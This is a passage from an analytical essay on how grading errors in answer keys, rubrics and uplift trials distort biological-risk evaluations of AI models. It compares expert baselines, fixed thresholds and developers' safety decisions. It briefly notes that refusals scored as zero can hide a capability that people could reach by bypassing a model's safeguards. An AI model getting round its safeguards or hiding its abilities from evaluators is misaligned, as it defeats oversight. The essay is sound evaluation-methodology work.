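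A fixed threshold lacks this protection. Suppose an evaluator decides that a model should cause concern if it solves half the problems, and doesn't test any people for comparison. With *s* = 0.7, a model must actually solve about 71% of the problems to score 50%. No model could reach a threshold of 75%, because even a perfect one would score 70%. The 60% threshold in the example by McCaslin and colleagues is the score of science undergraduates on the same test, so it works as a baseline even though it is stated as a fixed number.

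A baseline can become a fixed threshold if evaluators change the marking without re-marking the experts' answers. Suppose an evaluator adds answers to the key, which raises *s* from 0.7 to 0.9, and re-marks only the model. The model now scores 45% and clears the old 36.4% threshold, although it has not improved and the strong expert would still score higher under the new key. Evaluators should therefore keep the experts' original answers and re-mark them whenever they change the key, the grader or the set of questions.

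The protection also fails if experts' and models' answers are marked differently. The table shows the effect on the 36.4% threshold for three combinations of expert and model sensitivity, again assuming that no wrong answer gets credit.

| Sensitivity for experts | Sensitivity for the model | True share of an expert who scores 36.4% | Model's true share | Model's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
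| 0.7 | 0.7 | 52% | 50% | 35.0% | correctly placed below the expert |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 40% | 50% | 35.0% | wrongly placed below the expert |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 52% | 42% | 37.8% | wrongly placed above the expert |

The false reassurance in the second row is likely when the human test takers have the same background as the test's writers. Biologists from similar laboratories tend to suspect the same faults first, and they write short answers like those in the key. A model trained on text about many laboratories may suggest a less common cause or mention the expected one only briefly in a long discussion.

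The third row is more likely when the protocols are public. A model that has memorized the published version may detect which number has changed without understanding why the change matters. Its answers will then match the key unusually often. TroubleshootingBench reduces this risk by using unpublished protocols, but it may increase the opposite risk, since the key now depends on the practices of one scientist's laboratory.

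### Answers drawn from real laboratory work

Newer benchmarks try to replace the inserted error with something closer to what scientists do. Sivakumar and colleagues at Benchling, whose software many biologists use to record experiments, compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own work. They turned the differences into 149 tasks based on 96 protocols. Each task has a weighted rubric based on the change the scientist made and its effects on later steps. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task.

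Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. No human experts took the test, so nobody knows whether a good biologist would score higher or lower than 59.2%. The researchers relied on the reviewers' judgement that the questions were answerable, but an answerable question can still have more than one answer.

The fact that scientists actually made a modification is good evidence that it was sensible, but it doesn't show that other modifications would have been worse. Scientists often choose a modification because of the reagents and instruments they have. The reviewers rated the relevance and soundness of the question, the depth and accuracy of the rubric, and the overall quality of the task. A task could be rated highly on all of these even if its rubric gave little credit to other sound modifications.

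The models had particular trouble with tasks that required expert judgment about the most likely explanation or the best approach. Competent scientists are also most likely to disagree on these tasks, so a narrow rubric could account for some of the failures. But others were real errors that no reasonable addition to the rubric would make acceptable. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes models that treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence of impurity, or accepted a measurement without considering calibration.

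Scores also depend on whether they reflect average or best performance. If a perfect judge picked the best of ten attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5's score would rise to about 75%. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too close to separate on single attempts, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead on the best of ten. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting both the mean and the maximum, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The maximum probably overstates what a novice could get from a model, since a novice cannot tell which of ten answers is best. Taking the maximum also tends to select answers that the grader happened to mark too generously.

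Sivakumar and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which is reasonable for a test of how useful a model is to scientists. If a dangerous-capability evaluation used the same rule, a model that knew the answer but refused to give it would look incapable. Someone who later bypassed the refusals could use an ability that was not reflected in the score.

### Expert rubrics

Liu, Ho and colleagues use rubrics in *LifeSciBench* because comparing scientific work with one reference answer often cannot show whether it is good. OpenAI developed the benchmark, which has 750 tasks by 173 experts and an average of 25 criteria per task. Each task needed either an answer that reviewers could verify or agreement from at least 90% of the relevant experts. This rule makes the marking more reliable, but it probably also excludes problems on which good scientists disagree, which troubleshooters also have to handle.

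One of the published examples shows how a rubric can still favour a particular answer. The task provides data from a cervical tumour and asks for the one or two most promising treatment targets. The rubric has 76 points and a pass mark of 70%. It lists five possible targets but gives extra credit for recommending two of them, NECTIN4 and HER3. A response that discusses and recommends only those two, and gets everything else right, can earn 61 points (80%). An equally good response that chooses TROP2 and HER2 instead can earn only 39 points (51%).

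The data may well favour NECTIN4 and HER3, in which case the difference is fair. But the task also asks for four statistics on each recommended target, and the rubric gives points only for those on a fifth target, F3, so correct statistics for NECTIN4 earn nothing.

Pass marks make such details matter more. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for life sciences, had the highest average score, 57.6%, but passed only 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. Some of the failing responses lacked something essential. Others may have failed because the rubric did not anticipate their approach. Only experts who had not seen the rubric could establish how many, by rating the responses again.

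In RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied rubrics to whole protocols. They asked 11 models, all now outdated, for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary tests, their model grader did about as well as human experts using the same rubrics, but the researchers want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also mention the order of steps as a problem in rubric design. Two protocols can prepare the same materials in different orders and both work, but if the rubric requires one order, a human or model grader will reject the other.

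### What developers should report about grading

McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria, nine of which concern how evaluators build and mark a test. Besides the origin of the answer key and the treatment of ambiguous questions, they ask developers to report:

- the number of questions, the answer format and any scoring rule that could change the result;
- the qualifications and number of human graders, their instructions, whether they knew who or what had written each answer, how they settled disagreements and how often they agreed;
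- which model served as a grader, any changes made to it, its instructions, how many times it marked each answer, and how well it agreed with experts or another grader.

Under other criteria, a developer should state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose these thresholds before running the test. It should also report any differences between how it tested the models and how the human baseline was measured. For example, if experts marked the human answers but a stricter program marked the models' answers, the shared error would no longer cancel out when their scores are compared.

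McCaslin and colleagues warn that rigid marking can hide real ability, for instance if a grader rejects an answer because it uses different units. They cite work by Persaud and colleagues, in which evaluators started with criteria that were too rigid and corrected them over several rounds. OpenAI similarly adjusted both the rubric and the model grader for its long-form questions on biological risk after feedback from a biosecurity expert. Such corrections improve a test, but evaluators should check them on new answers, because they may only have fitted the rubric to the responses they read.

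A developer could meet all these criteria and still use a narrow answer key, because the standard assesses only how well the test is reported. It also covers agreement between graders but not sensitivity or the false-positive rate. In one of its invented examples of good reporting, a model grader's marks have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with experts' marks. But a grader can rank answers well and still mark them all too high or all too low, as the resistance scores in Jin and colleagues' study showed.

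In another of the invented examples, graders discussed their disagreements and excluded the 7% of responses on which they could not agree. In a third, graders disagreed most often about responses that were technically correct but used unusual terms or methods. If both happened in the same evaluation, the exclusions would remove many of the responses that could have shown that the answer key was too narrow.

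### How developers have used the results

Anthropic (CBRN-3), OpenAI ("High") and Google DeepMind (CCL-1) define their first serious biological threshold in similar ways. Ho and Berg summarise it as the ability to give meaningful help to people with modest resources and a moderate scientific background. In 2025, Anthropic took the precaution of releasing Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had designed for this level. It did not claim that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule out the capability as it had for every earlier model.

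OpenAI reached a different conclusion about gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It first trained a version of the model to comply with dangerous requests and to do as well as possible on biology, since anyone could attempt the same once the weights were public. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version was below the High level. According to the card, the model was strong on written questions about biology but fell short on complex protocol debugging and could not interpret images. The evidence for caution therefore came partly from multiple-choice tests, while the reassuring evidence came partly from short-answer tests, where good answers may have been marked wrong because they didn't match the key. This doesn't show that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, because the model would also have needed to do better than the experts after a fair re-rating of both, and nobody knows whether it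 would have.

OpenAI and Meta have also compared their open models with models other companies had already published. In May 2026, Meta rated the biological risk of its Code World Model as moderate because the model generally scored no higher than three other open models. On a SecureBio test of molecular biology, experts scored 33.0%, the Meta model 32.7% and the other three between 38.5% and 47.4%. Meta therefore did not treat an expert-level score as a reason to withhold the model.

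This kind of comparison cancels errors that affect all the models equally, as an expert baseline does. It can support a claim that one more model adds little risk, but not a claim that the whole group is safe, because the comparison would look the same if the answer key understated every model's ability by a third.

Ho and Berg describe the next thresholds, Anthropic's CBRN-4 and OpenAI's "Critical", as the ability to give meaningful help to well-resourced experts or groups of experts. Matching a typical biologist on a troubleshooting test is weak evidence of this ability, because such experts can already troubleshoot. An evaluator needs to know whether the model can do work that the experts could not do, or could do only much more slowly.

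### Can novel work have a reference answer?

Nobody can write the answer to an unsolved scientific problem in advance. Evaluators can sometimes work around this by using a result that its discoverers have not yet published, so the model has not seen it, or by hiding a known pattern in artificial data. Liu and colleagues describe GeneBench, a quantitative biology benchmark that uses the second method, with problems designed so that only one route leads to the correct result.

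Both methods give a reliable answer key, but they test whether a model can find something that someone already knows. A model that solved an unpublished problem by a different and better approach might lose marks. A problem with only one route to the answer avoids this, but it also removes the choice of approach, which is a large part of original research.

When a task has no known answer, evaluators can sometimes test the product directly, as with the PCR primers. If no safe or affordable test exists, experts have to judge the model's proposal, preferably alongside human proposals and without knowing which are which. The experts may still be too sceptical of unfamiliar ideas or too easily impressed by them. Later experiments on a sample of harmless proposals would show whether they had erred in either direction.

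Meta's private protocol test shows how easily an evaluation can lose alternative approaches. Outside experts wrote protocols for 15 low-risk organisms, including variants for other methods and conditions, which brought the total to 60. These variants are a good basis for crediting more than one approach, but the finished test consists of 400 multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. The variants broaden the material that the questions cover, but a model cannot propose its own method.

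### Do benchmarks overstate practical ability?

Narrow answer keys, as discussed above, may cause benchmarks to underestimate models. Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks may also exaggerate how much practical help a model would give. They point out that models have exceeded expert scores on most public biology tests, and that these tests nearly always leave out much of the complexity of real work. For example, the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and in practice anyone could look up the correct published protocol.

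Physical work presents further obstacles. Some skills come only from practice, so a person who knows what to do may still do it badly. Equipment and laboratory space are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. Ho and Berg think people sometimes overstate the obstacle of hand skills, since expert virologists do not seem to regard them as much more important than other barriers. They also note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

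A narrow key affects the estimate of how many acceptable answers a model gives, while the physical obstacles affect how much those answers help, so one problem does not offset the other. Correcting the key could raise a model's score from 35% to 50% without making anyone better at laboratory work. A faulty key should still be corrected, even though laboratory work is difficult, because an evaluator who wants to estimate practical help needs to know how good the advice was.

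Ho and Berg regard poor performance on these benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good performance as ambiguous. This is sensible if low scores are accurate. But if the answer key rejects many acceptable answers, low scores are ambiguous too, and evaluators can no longer use them as good evidence that a model adds little risk.

They conclude that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the risk is plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions. They expect that researchers will need trials in which people do physical laboratory work with a model's help to answer the sceptics.

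## Measuring uplift with an imperfect score

In the simplest uplift study, one group of novices has a model and internet search, another has internet search only, and graders mark both groups' answers by the same method. Researchers report uplift as either the difference or the ratio between the two groups' success rates. Scoring errors affect these two measures differently.

### Equal errors in both groups

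Suppose the task is to diagnose failed PCRs. A share *a*₀ of the answers are acceptable in the group without the model, and a share *a*₁ in the group with it. The measured shares are *m*₀ and *m*₁. If *s* and *f* are the same for both groups, the measured difference is (*s* − *f*) times the true one, as it is for two models. Applying the formula for a measured score to each group and dividing gives the measured ratio,

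*m*₁ / *m*₀ = (*f* + (*s* − *f*) · *a*₁) / (*f* + (*s* − *f*) · *a*₀).

If the method never credits an unacceptable answer (*f* = 0), *s* cancels and the ratio is correct, even if the method misses many acceptable answers. If *f* is above zero, both groups get credit for some unacceptable answers. This raises the weaker group's score by a larger proportion, so the ratio moves towards 1.

The table shows this for true rates of 10% and 40%. The last column gives the odds ratio, which many statistical models produce. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the true odds are 1/9 and 2/3, and their ratio is 6.

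| Marking | Without the model | With the model | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0 | 8.0% | 32.0% | 24.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 | 12.5% | 35.0% | 22.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

A false-positive rate of only 5% reduces the ratio from 4 to 2.8. Nine in ten unassisted answers are unacceptable, and those wrongly given credit account for 4.5 of that group's 12.5 points. Before reporting a ratio, evaluators should therefore have experts re-rate the unassisted answers that earned credit. The odds ratio shrinks even when the false-positive rate is zero.

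Equal errors cannot create uplift where there is none, but they can mislead an evaluator who uses a fixed threshold. If the threshold for concern is a threefold increase, the measured ratio of 2.8 falls below it, although the true ratio is 4.

### Different errors in each group

Differential scoring error can do more damage. If *f* = 0 but the sensitivity is *s*₀ without the model and *s*₁ with it, the measured ratio is

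*m*₁ / *m*₀ = (*s*₁ / *s*₀) · (*a*₁ / *a*₀).

The next table again uses true rates of 10% and 40%. Its last column gives the number of participants each group needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, if each participant gives one answer.

| Sensitivity without the model | Sensitivity with the model | Measured rates | Difference in points | Ratio | Participants per group |
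|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% and 40% | 30 | 4.0 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8% and 32% | 24 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% and 20% | 12 | 2.5 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5% and 32% | 27 | 6.4 | 29 |

The group sizes come from the usual approximation,

*n* = 7.85 · [*m*₀(1 − *m*₀) + *m*₁(1 − *m*₁)] / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)²,

where 7.85 reflects the 80% chance and a two-sided 5% significance level. Equal sensitivities of 0.8 with *f* = 0.05 would require 53 participants per group. If the marking misses half of the good answers from the model's users, a study with 40 people per group would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Its researchers would probably report no significant uplift from a model that quadruples the success rate.

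If the grader's error rates differ between the groups, the scores can also show an effect where none exists. Suppose 40% of the answers are acceptable in both groups. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.8 for the group without the model and 0.5 for the group with it, the model appears to reduce success from 32% to 20%. If the sensitivities are swapped, it appears to raise success from 20% to 32%. Unequal false-positive rates have similar effects. Suppose 10% of answers are acceptable in each group and the grader credits all of them. If it also credits one in ten bad answers from the model's users but none from the others, the scores are 19% for the model's users and 10% for the others.

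Which group has more good answers marked wrong probably depends on where the answer key came from and who applies it. Mechanical matching and keys based on one laboratory's experience tend to penalise people who use a model, for the same reasons they can penalise a model working alone.

Other scoring methods favour participants who use the model. A rubric drawn from published protocols will often resemble the model's training text, while an unassisted novice may describe the right cause in everyday words that a strict grader does not accept. A model grader may also give too much credit to answers in its own style, as Gemini did when it graded its own proofs. Uplift studies in biology mostly use rubrics or multiple choice rather than exact matching of free text, so they seem somewhat more likely to overstate the uplift ratio than to understate it. This is a guess, however, and understating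 uplift could do more harm than overstating it.

To measure the error directly, experts have to re-rate both groups' answers, which takes a lot of time. They would need about 36 acceptable answers per group to distinguish a sensitivity of 0.8 from one of 0.5 with the same statistical power. If only a tenth of the unassisted answers are acceptable, they would have to read about 360 of them to find 36.

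### A study with questions and coding tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having several models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding or design task each, with or without the models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

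The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, and multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%. Novices with models were therefore about 3.5 times as accurate, not 4.16 times.

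How scoring errors could have changed this ratio depends on the task set.

| Task set | Tasks | Time limit per task | How Zhang and colleagues scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours | credit for selecting every correct statement and no others |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | the same |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | the same |
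| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | one correct option |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | described once as one correct option and once as a short answer |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours | short answers, marking rule not reported |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 3 | 5 hours | coding tasks, marking rule not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours | six-part design task, with a rubric for at least the last part |

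On the first three tests, participants answer by ticking statements, so wording cannot affect their scores. Sensitivity can differ between the groups only if they choose different sets of statements that experts would also accept. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. It is very unlikely that the two groups gave acceptable answers equally often, because the marking would then have had to reject more than four fifths of the acceptable unassisted answers and none of the assisted ones.

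However, the all-or-nothing rule enlarges the ratio. If each question had five independently judged statements, as in the earlier example (the real questions have four to ten), a score of 5.1% would correspond to judging 55% of the statements correctly, and 27.7% to judging 77% correctly. The models' users would be right 1.4 times as often about single statements but 5.4 times as often about whole questions. The whole-question ratio is more relevant to work that one mistake would ruin, and the single-statement ratio to work in which people can notice and correct mistakes.

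Zhang and colleagues also counted how many ticks a participant would have to add or remove to match the key. On all three tests, participants who used the models were closer to the key at every checkpoint. The all-or-nothing rule therefore did not create their advantage, although it partly determined the size of the ratio.

By the same arithmetic, the expert virologists' average of about 22% would correspond to getting 74% of single statements right, so the novices' lead of 5.5 points could come from about three more correct statements in a hundred. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Assisted novices again scored higher than the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, at 41.3% to 31.0%, but the experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, at 32.5% to 25.3%.

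Guessing moves the ratio towards 1. A person who ticks at least one of five statements at random matches the key one time in 31. If each of the 60 virology questions received one unassisted answer, guessing alone would produce about two correct answers. The actual score corresponds to about three, and one more correct answer would have reduced the ratio from 5.4 to about 4. A few participants also found questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers, but anyone who did could have scored well without a model.

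The open tasks are harder to assess. Cai (2025) explains in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark asks for scripts or protocols that carry out a single biological task. His organisation, SecureBio, has confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by models work. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they marked the answers by running them or by comparing them with a reference.

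On one of the three coding tasks, people with models scored 77.8% on average and people without them scored 16.7%. About 15 people took each task, so these figures would fit seven successes out of nine with models and one out of six without. If the marking had wrongly rejected just one unassisted answer, the true ratio between the two groups' scores would be 2.3 instead of 4.7. On another coding task, nobody scored. The task may have been too difficult, or the marking may have rejected good answers from both groups.

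Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models did not help. Participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone received the published paper behind the task, so the unassisted group did not have to search for it. The marking may also have contributed. If the criteria follow the paper's design, participants who kept to it would lose fewer marks than those who adopted a valid alternative from a model. The researchers did not test this.

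The instructions for the last part of that task also mistakenly omitted a section worth three of the ten criteria. The researchers therefore scored the novices on the other seven, but scored models working alone on all ten. On this part, the two groups of novices can be compared with each other but not with the models.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the whole uplift, because the effect is large even where the wording of an answer doesn't affect its score. The size of the uplift is much less certain, because the 4.16 figure combines all-or-nothing tests, scores close to chance and open tasks with unknown marking rules.

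### A laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured physical work instead of answers. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were told what they had to achieve but received no protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

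The first of the five tasks was accurate pipetting. The main outcome was completing all of three others: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Instruments counted living cells and measured the amount and purity of DNA, and a participant passed by reaching the required numbers, so the researchers did not need to anticipate the participant's method. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used a model. Any scoring error should therefore have affected the groups about equally. The DNA task did have a reference, a target sequence that the assembled DNA had to match apart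 from a list of permitted variants. This is a sound use of a single reference because the task specified the product.

A numerical threshold that is too high still rejects sound work, just as a narrow answer key does. After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the required virus yield to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little of one ingredient for participants to reach the original threshold. They matched the new threshold to what their own staff had achieved, and made the change before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant was in.

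Unlimited attempts create the opposite risk. If an inadequate sample had a 2% chance of passing because of measurement error, a participant who submitted ten such samples would have an 18% chance of at least one false pass. The group that submitted more samples would then get more false passes. Hong and colleagues report no evidence that this happened, and in the cell task the people with models needed fewer attempts.

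The small number of successes is a more serious problem. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only nine people in the whole trial completed the three tasks. By the formula above, detecting a true increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people per group. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that models are useless for such work. It does suggest that models did not multiply the success rate several times, since the interval excludes ratios above 2.62.

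Outcomes with more successes suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards to all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

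Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On every step except the last one in DNA assembly, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. This analysis uses more of the data than a count of completed tasks does. But counting steps might misstate the progress of a participant whose method skipped or reordered some of them, as fixed milestones did in *EngTrace*.

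### Why the two results differ

If models had helped as much in the laboratory as they did on the questions, 3.5 times as many people would have completed the three tasks with a model as without one. From a base of 6.6%, that would be about 23%, or 18 of the 77 people with models instead of the four who did. Measurement error could hide such an effect only if the laboratory missed more than three quarters of the successes in the group with models and none in the other group. That is hardly credible with instruments and mixed samples. Scoring can explain part of the gap between the studies, especially where the all-or-nothing rule enlarged the ratio, but probably not most of it.

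The models, all now more than a year old, were of much the same generation, so they are not the explanation either. The work was very different. A test question gives the relevant facts, often lists the possible answers, and can be pasted straight into a chat window. In the laboratory, people had to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it before a model could help. Of those with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image.

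They also had to do the work by hand. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily recognise, often proposing wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as those without.

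Poor use of the models lowered scores in both studies. On the molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. A novice who copied that model's answers would have matched its score, so a narrow answer key cannot explain the gap. The participants must sometimes have rejected good advice, asked poor questions or relied on a weaker model. In the laboratory study, the people who used models most were no more likely to succeed in the cell task.

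The time available and the participants' backgrounds also differed. The unassisted group in the laboratory had eight weeks to learn, and more than half of them mastered the cell task. Half of the laboratory participants came from biological fields, but few had much practical experience. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions, by contrast, had not studied science. A model may add less for someone with the background and time to learn from other sources.

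A fairer comparison would measure both plans and laboratory results for the same people. Each participant would write a plan for a harmless laboratory task, and experts who did not know which participants had access to a model would judge whether it should work. The participant would then carry it out. If models improved the plans but not the results, the obstacle would lie in the physical work. The results would also test the experts' judgments, because some plans they had rejected might succeed.

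### Trials by developers

Anthropic has tested whether Claude helps people plan work that they do not carry out. For Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic states that biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) names the consultancy Deloitte as the grader and lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (OpenAI had published a study of people doing text-based tasks in 2024.)

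According to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic found that Opus 4 helped significantly more than Google search or its earlier models. A rubric built around known steps may have exaggerated that advantage if Claude's advice followed the same published sources as the rubric. It may also have hidden some of the advantage if Claude led participants to workable steps that the rubric omitted. The groups were so small that one or two unusually able participants could also change the result considerably.

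Anthropic describes a later trial more fully in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a task with a published solution. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each covering an error that alone would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview.

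Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the internet group. Five protocols that Mythos Preview produced without a human participant averaged 4.0. In an earlier trial, users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than users of Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference does not show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

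Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average with Mythos Preview was below 1.8 failures. Because this score counts failures, a grader who rejects sound but unfamiliar steps makes the model look less capable. If graders wrongly failed one sound gate in ten, even flawless protocols would average 1.8 failures and so would not fall below Anthropic's threshold.

The measured 4.3 is probably too high for such errors to change the conclusion. For the true average to be below 1.8, the graders would have to be wrong about more than half of the recorded failures. In *EngTrace*, experts judged about a third of the missing milestones unnecessary, and a similar error rate here would still leave about 2.9 failures. If future results are closer to 1.8, experts would need to re-rate the failed gates. It is unclear from the system card whether the graders knew which group had written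 each protocol. If they did, their expectations could have affected the comparison between groups.

In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts independently judged each plan. The experts concluded that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Judging plans on their merits avoids the problem of a narrow answer key, but Anthropic describes no control group that worked without the model, so the experts had to estimate what the participants would have written on their own.

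*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for a later model, urges the company to expand its evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests with third parties. Larger groups of participants would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but would not correct a scoring error that differs between groups.
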